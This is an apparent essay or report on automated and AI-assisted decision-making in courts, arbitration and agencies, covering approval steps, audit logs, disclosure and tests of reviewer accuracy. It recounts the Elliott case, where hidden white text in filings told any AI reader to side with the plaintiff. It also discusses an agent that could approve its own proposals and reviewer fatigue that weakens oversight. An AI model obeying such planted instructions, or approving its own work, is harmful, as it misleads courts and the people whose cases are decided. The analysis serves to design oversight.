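In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had relied on a letter that no official had read. He owed tax and a large interest charge. An officer typed some details into a system that produced letters from a template, and the resulting letter offered to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including the interest. He paid on time, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest.

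The taxpayer argued that the letter was a decision to waive the rest. The appeal judges of the Federal Court held, by two to one, that it wasn't. The majority said a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and the officer had never concluded that the taxpayer could keep the money. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to keep up with agencies' growing use of automated systems, and that an agency should not be able to disown a result it had communicated in this way.

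The majority's test fits the idea that only a person can hold decision authority, but the taxpayer bore the consequences. The tax office had chosen the template system and its officer had used it badly, yet the office could disregard the letter. Applied to MiDAS, the same test might have helped claimants, since a fraud finding that no one had considered would not be a decision the agency could enforce. It might also have hurt them, because a right of appeal often depends on there being a decision to appeal.

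Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating the computer's output as an official's decision. Section 495A of the Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats each result as the minister's own. This gives an applicant a decision to challenge and a person to bring the challenge against. But it also means the minister legally makes decisions that no person has considered, which is close to what the market agencies complained of in *Morgan*.

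In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the official would have had no discretion or margin of judgement. German tax law also lets taxpayers send their return to a person by writing in a free-text box on it. These laws rely on the statutory exception in Article 22 of the GDPR.

The free-text box would have helped a Michigan claimant who had something to explain, but not one who never saw the questionnaire. The test of discretion is also incomplete. Whether someone lied is arguably a question of fact that leaves an official no discretion, yet MiDAS couldn't determine it. A better test would also require that the records contain the fact needed to decide the case.

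### Consent in arbitration

In arbitration, the parties hire a private decision-maker instead of going to court, so they can agree to more automation than a court could impose. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that need no hearing. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past awards and that its rules took effect in February 2026.

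Both sides must opt in to the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. They submit their documents, and the software summarises the claims and evidence for them to correct. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's ruling. A human arbitrator, whom the software picks from the association's list, can edit the analysis and the draft before issuing the award. The association's page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes the result as "100% Human Judgment".

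That description is generous, because the parties consent to a preliminary AI decision that a person then reviews. The arbitrator therefore works much like a judge who reads Learned Hand's proposed ruling before forming a view. The parties can correct the summaries but never see the AI's analysis or draft award, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed or object to an argument that appeared only in the draft. Still, two construction companies are free to give up those abilities to save money, but a borrower who accepted the same process in the small print of a loan would have had much less choice.

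The association advertises savings of at least 35% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. Those figures probably rest on very few cases, because the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

When an arbitrator uses AI without the parties' consent, the losing side may challenge the award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing side alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI, partly because a 29-page award arrived soon after the final briefs. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the allegation, as Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* explains. A Canadian court has since set aside an award for overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. Such challenges matter more in arbitration than in court because arbitration usually has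 no ordinary appeal. Under several of the AAA's rules, an arbitrator can correct a typing or arithmetic error after the award but can't reconsider who should have won.

### What AI agents do in courts so far

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, published a report on AI agents in the justice system on 5 October 2026. *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026), a summary by the law firm TLT, lists checking that filings are complete, routing cases and scheduling hearings as the uses with the widest support. None of these tasks decides who wins, but software that wrongly marks a filing as incomplete can stop a case from starting.

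The report warns above all that agents will compound the faults of a failing system. The courts of England and Wales have spent over £1 billion on digital reform and still handle more than eight million paper forms a year. People without lawyers post family court documents to a scanning centre. An agent that receives a scan with a page missing may reject the application as incomplete, along with every other application from that batch.

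Bad records can delay a case even without an agent. In Lee County, North Carolina, staff scanned Paulino Castellanos's file into eCourts and then couldn't find it. His lawyer had to wait five days to ask for a lower bond, while Castellanos, who has severe arthritis, was in jail. The staff knew the file existed because they had scanned it, but an agent that searched the system and found nothing might have reported that there was no case.

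Most of what governments have said about agents in courts concerns the future. In June 2026 Britain's justice secretary, David Lammy, announced AI assistants for the Crown Courts, which hear serious criminal cases, and a tool to find cases that are ready for trial. Nation.Cymru's *AI court errors would be 'too much for society to comprehend'* reports that the assistants will go through controlled trials first. LBC's *AI is 'entering the courtroom to stay'* reports that Scotland's courts already use AI, but for transcription, summaries, translation and help with online forms. Bajina's *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?* notes that an April 2026 Law Society report found no evidence that lawyers were using agents in practice.

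Narrower software does write to court records. In 2018, the clerk's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, began using machine learning to read electronic filings and enter them on the docket. The software follows fixed steps to do one task, so it is closer to an automated clerk than to an agent that plans its own steps.

At an event Thomson Reuters hosted with the National Center for State Courts, panellists worried that agents act faster than people can review their actions. They advised courts to register every agent, classify it by risk and begin with low-risk tasks. This is sensible, but a task's risk depends on the systems connected to it. Updating a hearing date looks low-risk, but a missed hearing can lead to an arrest, as it did for Robertson.

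### The case for automating simple decisions, and the case against

Delay by people also harms those who are waiting. When eCourts failed to pass release orders to the jail in Mecklenburg County, clerks and magistrates had to correct the records by hand from a daily list of failures. With reliable automation, the detainees would have gone home sooner, and the judge would still have made the decision to release them. Requiring a person to approve every step would make such delays more common.

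Automation can also help people who would never ask to have their records sealed. Under its Clean Slate law, Pennsylvania has automatically sealed tens of millions of old criminal records since 2019. Before that, each person had to file a petition, and many who qualified didn't know it or couldn't afford a lawyer. Whether a record qualifies depends mostly on the offence, the sentence and the date, all of which the state already has on file. Anyone the software misses can still file a petition.

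These examples suggest letting software grant requests but leaving refusals to people. An agency could automatically approve a fee waiver for anyone who already receives public benefits and send every other application to an official. This works well when a mistaken approval harms only the state. It works less well between two private parties, because granting one party's request usually harms the other. If software wrongly accepts a tenant's late appeal, the landlord has to keep defending a case that should be over.

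The case against automation is strongest where the same mistake repeats. A careless official harms the people whose files they handle, and colleagues may notice. MiDAS applied the same faulty inference to tens of thousands of people, each of whom saw only their own letter. They also had to prove their innocence before anyone at the agency had considered whether they were guilty.

Appeals, which defenders of automation sometimes cite as a safeguard, help only people who receive the notice, understand it and can manage without the money until someone responds. Michigan could have made its findings much easier to reverse by sending the notice by post and collecting nothing until an official had read the file. The software could still have searched the records for mismatches, and a claimant flagged by mistake would have had to deal only with a letter and a phone call.

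## Building an approval step and a record that shows who decided

Michigan's software could take someone's wages over a mismatch between two records because nothing in it required a person to decide whether the claimant had lied. An approval step stops the software until an authorised person has decided. Some courts already have one. *eWarrants* (2025), a set of slides from Utah's Bureau of Criminal Identification (BCI), describes the state's electronic warrant system, in which a police officer logs in and submits a sworn statement, and a judge then approves or denies the warrant on screen. An AI agent could take the officer's place. Whether the judge would really be deciding depends on how the software handles permissions, deadlines and refusals, and on what it records.

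### Permission to read, propose and commit

Permissions in most office software control which files a user may open. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an agent also needs limits on the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. A court can start with three permissions: to read the file, to propose an entry or draft, and to commit it, which makes it official. An agent that can read and propose may put a draft order in the judge's queue, but only the judge's account can enter it on the docket.

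Separating permission to draft from permission to approve stops an unreviewed draft from becoming an order. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* reports that drafts from Judge Neals's and Judge Wingate's chambers reached the docket before the usual reviews. Software that blocked any order the judge had not personally approved would have stopped both, unless someone else in chambers could approve orders in the judge's name.

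If a judge gives a clerk the password, the record will show the judge approving orders that only the clerk saw. An AI agent that runs under the judge's account is worse, because it can approve its own proposals. The agent needs a separate account without permission to finalize orders.

### Approving one exact text

The software should tie each approval to a named person and to the exact words approved. When the judge approves a document, the software can store its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anyone alters even a comma. It then dockets only a document with a matching fingerprint, so nobody can post an earlier draft by mistake or change the order after approval.

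A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the judge read anything, because a judge who ticks "select all" can approve forty orders at once and every fingerprint will still match. A court could switch off bulk approval for contested matters but keep it where seeing several items together helps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend letting reviewers see related actions as a group. Eight notices about the same postponed hearing, for example, are easier to check side by side.

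A yes-or-no button also suits some decisions better than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of approval in Amazon's software for building agents. The user can confirm an action, or the agent can hand back control so the user can change the details or add information first. Confirmation may be enough for a hearing date, but for an award of damages it would be better to leave the amount blank and make the judge enter it.

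### Silence, refusal and reversal

If the judge does nothing, a proposed order should stay in the queue. Otherwise, a judge who is ill for a week could return to fifty orders that nobody approved. The drawback is delay, which is serious when the order would let someone out of jail. The software can reduce the delay by passing an unanswered order to another judge after a set time, but only if one is available. Utah, for example, has an on-call rotation of judges for warrants.

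Rejecting a proposal should take about as much effort as accepting it, unlike in the Home Office system that asks officials to explain only their rejections. If the tool has drafted a ruling, the judge can accept it with a signature but has to write a new one to reject it, so the software could prepare a draft for each side. It could also ask for the judge's provisional view before showing any draft, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend because people tend to agree with a recommendation they see first. But a judge in a hurry can type "grant" without opening the briefs, and anyone who must give a reason every time can paste in the same one.

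Each extra step also uses up the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, a tired reviewer is likely to keep clicking "approve". The paper models this effect and doesn't test it on people, but the Singapore report notes that Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified the same weakness. The report adds that Microsoft wants to send people only the uncertain or high-impact actions. That makes sense for routine notices, but a person or some software must then decide which actions are important enough for a judge to see. An action wrongly classed as routine would skip the approval step.

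The system could make reversal easier by holding each approved order for an hour before it takes effect, and by notifying every connected system if the judge later withdraws it. The delay only helps if someone notices the error within the hour. Withdrawing an order can also hide evidence of the error. When Wingate replaced his order, he removed the original from public view because he thought a flawed opinion would confuse people. He confirmed that the clerk's office would keep a copy. Marking an order "withdrawn" and leaving it readable would prevent the confusion and keep the mistake visible.

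### What the record should hold

For an appeal, the record needs to contain:

- the material the person saw, and the material the software received
- the tool, its version and the instructions someone gave it
- its complete output, including any draft the person rejected
- the changes the person made before approving
- the time spent, and the order in which the person opened the documents
- the person's reasons.

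The software and the judge may receive different material from the same file. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case described in Mondaq's *You Can Use AI In Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*, a plaintiff without a lawyer used tiny white text on the white background of court filings to instruct any AI reading them to agree with the plaintiff. The trick failed because the judge read a printed copy and the court doesn't use AI to decide filings. If the court did, a record of only what the judge saw would not have explained a strange recommendation from the software.

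The version matters because vendors update their tools, so the same request may produce a different draft a year later. The order of events can matter too. When Judge Jones suggested that Judge Rodriguez had used AI improperly in an election case, JetStream, a technology company, published a reply saying that Rodriguez had run the evidence through AI only after writing his opinion, to compare the two. A record with reliable times could have shown which came first.

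Darapaneni and colleagues would add a log entry each time one person or agent hands a draft to another. Without those entries, a judge's log could show that a draft came from a staff attorney but not that software wrote it.

### One entry, and what it proves

Suppose the judge in the supermarket case grants the shop's request for summary judgment. The shopper appeals, and the appeals court sees this invented log entry:

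| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Motion | Supermarket's request for summary judgment, 412 pages |
| Tool | Drafting assistant, version 3.2; on Monday a staff attorney asked it to "draft a ruling on this motion" |
| Output | Nine-page draft granting the request, with no mention of the customer who saw water on the floor |
| Judge's provisional view | Tuesday, 8:58: "Probably grant" |
| Documents the judge opened | Both briefs, 8:31 to 8:56; the draft, 9:04 to 9:17; customer's sworn statement not opened |
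| Changes | One paragraph deleted, two sentences added about the cleaner's rounds |
| Reasons | "Nothing shows the water was there long enough for staff to find it" |
| Approval | 9:17, judge's own account; fingerprint matches the order on the docket |

The court can infer that someone using the judge's account approved exactly this text. It can also infer that the account holder leaned towards the supermarket before opening the draft, which is some evidence that the draft didn't supply the result. An independent-basis statement can't show this, because the judge usually writes it after seeing the tool's output.

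The stated reason is wrong, because the customer swore that she saw water half an hour before the fall. The appeals judges could find this in the file without any log, and would probably reverse because witnesses disagreed about an important fact. The log adds a likely explanation for the error: the tool left out the customer's statement and the judge never opened it. This explanation could matter more to other people than to the shopper, since the tool may be leaving out testimony in their cases too.

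But the entry doesn't prove that the judge was unaware of the statement. The shopper's brief probably described it, and the judge may have read a paper copy. The entry also doesn't show whether the judge spent those 25 minutes reading the briefs or talking on the phone. The staff attorney might have mentioned on Monday that the draft favoured the supermarket, in which case the provisional view was less independent than it looks. Nobody can tell from the log whether the judge would have granted the request without the draft.

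### Why the court may never see the log

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court protected the Secretary of Agriculture from questions about how he reached his decision. Justice Frankfurter wrote that such an examination of a judge would be "destructive of judicial responsibility". Lawyers for the agencies challenging the decision had relied heavily on a memorandum, disregarded by the Secretary, in which one of his officials raised points in their favour. An AI draft that a judge rejects is the modern equivalent. The losing side would want to see it, and the judge would have a good argument under *Morgan* for refusing.

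Confidentiality also lets judges try out an idea in a draft and abandon it. Courts already try to protect this confidentiality when they use AI. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2024) warned judges about putting draft material into open AI systems that may keep it. DC Courts' *Guide to Artificial Intelligence* tells judges and staff to avoid giving an AI tool anything that could disclose internal deliberations. A log of provisional views and reading times would be a detailed account of those deliberations, so the court should hold it, not the vendor.

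In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court recognized exceptions to *Morgan*, saying that officials might have to explain their decisions if there were strong signs of bad faith or if they had made no formal findings at the time. Courts have not settled whether *Morgan* or *Overton Park* covers a log that software writes automatically.

A recent case shows how much questioning officials can reveal. In April 2025 identical emails ended National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to more than 1,400 people and organisations. The emails were "purportedly signed" by the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, according to an early order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025). Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new office that was cutting federal spending, later admitted in depositions that they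 had used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports. They gave it short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related to DEI.

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in May 2026 that DOGE, not the chairman or anyone else at the NEH, had carried out the terminations and had no legal power to do so. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* quotes this finding. The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, according to SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*. She also said that nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. An approval log would have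 shown whether McDonald approved each termination. Without one, the plaintiffs needed a lawsuit and sworn testimony to find out whether the person named on the emails had made the decisions.

Parties have much less chance of questioning a judge. Wingate ruled in August 2025 that he had no obligation to explain the errors in his order, and he gave a fuller account only after a senator asked. Misconduct investigations can also produce an explanation. An Oklahoma judge told a state investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two cases that don't exist, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

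A workable compromise would separate facts about the software from facts about the judge's thinking. The court could put the tool's name, its version, the task it performed and the approval on the public record. It could seal the provisional view, the rejected drafts and the reading times, and let another judge inspect them privately if the ruling contained an error such as an invented witness. The inspecting judge would still learn things that *Morgan* normally protects, so the court would need a clear rule about when to allow an inspection.

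### Telling the parties that the court used AI

Most courts leave disclosure to the judge. FedScoop reports that interim guidance for the federal courts recommends considering whether to disclose AI use. CalMatters reports that the Los Angeles and Riverside courts in California require disclosure only when AI wrote the whole document, and that both refused to say whether plaintiffs know the courts are testing the AI tool Learned Hand on their cases. A Los Angeles spokesperson said the tests used motions that judges had already decided, though the contract also allows tests on pending ones. Some judges disclose AI use voluntarily. The Connecticut judge in *Elliott* acknowledged using AI-assisted tools to prepare the decision, and also reported checking the work independently and taking responsibility for it.

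The best argument for disclosure is that the parties are most likely to notice a mistake and have the strongest reason to look for one. A shopper who knows that software summarised the testimony can ask whether the summary includes the customer. Disclosure after the ruling is less useful, because the shopper then has to appeal. A false statement also does more damage in a ruling than in a lawyer's brief. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge who helped write guidelines for the judiciary, says in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that when judges make such mistakes, "it becomes the law".

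Opponents can point out that ordinary legal software now includes AI. Wingate wrote in his letter that even the tool his clerks use to check citations contains it. If every ruling carried a notice, the parties would learn almost nothing from it. Losing parties might also use their appeals to attack the software instead of the ruling's actual faults. Judges don't normally announce which clerk drafted an opinion, and some might stop using a helpful tool, or keep quiet about it, if disclosure invited suspicion. Many already seem reluctant to talk. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a survey of 135 judges in San Diego County drew responses from only 10% to 12%, and that most were unwilling to discuss their AI use.

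Disclosure could also help people manipulate the tool, but keeping quiet about it evidently doesn't stop them from trying. The plaintiff in *Elliott* hid instructions for AI in filings to a court that didn't use AI to decide them. Checking filings for hidden text might deter such attempts.

The most serious objection is that notices would become meaningless, but a narrower rule would address it. A court could tell the parties when software has summarised the evidence, proposed a result or drafted the reasons, without disclosing its use of spelling and citation checkers. For a contested motion, it could post the draft before the hearing, as California judges already do with tentative rulings.

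### Testing whether the review is real

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a court's reviewers are actually reviewing, as with the fee official's 98%. Suppose two staff attorneys each accept 98 of 100 proposals. The first attorney's tool made two mistakes, and the attorney rejected both. The second attorney's tool made twelve, and the attorney rejected only two of them, so ten mistakes got through.

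Recording the time spent on each case adds some information. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studied over 33,000 applications in Utah's warrant system, which records when a judge opens and approves each one. Judges eventually approved 98%, and 93% on the first submission. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds of opening it.

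The 98% could mean that judges approve almost anything, or that officers submit only strong applications because a judge will read them. The short review times are harder to justify, but some warrants are short. Even Connor Boyack, whose campaign group criticised similar figures in 2018, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that a judge might manage a very simple one in thirty seconds. But judges spent hardly any longer on long applications than on short ones, which is more telling. De Figueiredo calls the link between length and time "extremely weak" in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026). The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained some inaccuracies. Electronic warrants may not be to blame for the short reviews, since a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median time of two minutes and twelve seconds.

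Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching how reviews change over time. A reviewer may be tiring if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if disagreements become rarer as the work gets harder. But a better tool would also produce fewer disagreements. To tell whether the reviewer is tiring or the tool has improved, a court needs to know how many errors there were to find.

A court can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some in their work. Suppose it takes fifty correct drafts, puts one known error in each, such as a wrong payment date, and mixes them with ordinary work over three months. The software must block every planted draft from the docket, even if a reviewer approves it. If reviewers catch 41 of the 50 errors, their catch rate is 82%.

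Fifty is a small sample, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, works like this:

*centre = (0.82 + 1.92/50) ÷ (1 + 3.84/50) = 0.797*

*margin = 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/50 + 0.96/50²) ÷ (1 + 3.84/50) = 0.105*

The interval runs from about 69% to 90%, so reviewers could be missing anywhere from one error in ten to almost one in three. If they caught 36 of 50 (72%) in the next test, the court couldn't be confident that their work had got worse. With 200 planted errors and the same 82% catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 76% to 87%.

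The result applies only to the kinds of error that the court planted. Wrong dates are easy to create and fairly easy to catch, so a test made up of them would overstate how well reviewers catch missing testimony. The court should also plant omissions and report separately how often reviewers catch them.

Asking reviewers how carefully they checked is not enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Many missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A better display may not make reviewers more accurate either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more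 confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

All this measurement is also surveillance of the reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use the data to judge performance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of its purpose. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Testing judges is more delicate than testing staff attorneys, because a chief judge who knows a colleague's catch rate could use it to put pressure on that colleague. A court could publish one combined figure for all its judges and show each judge's result only to that judge.
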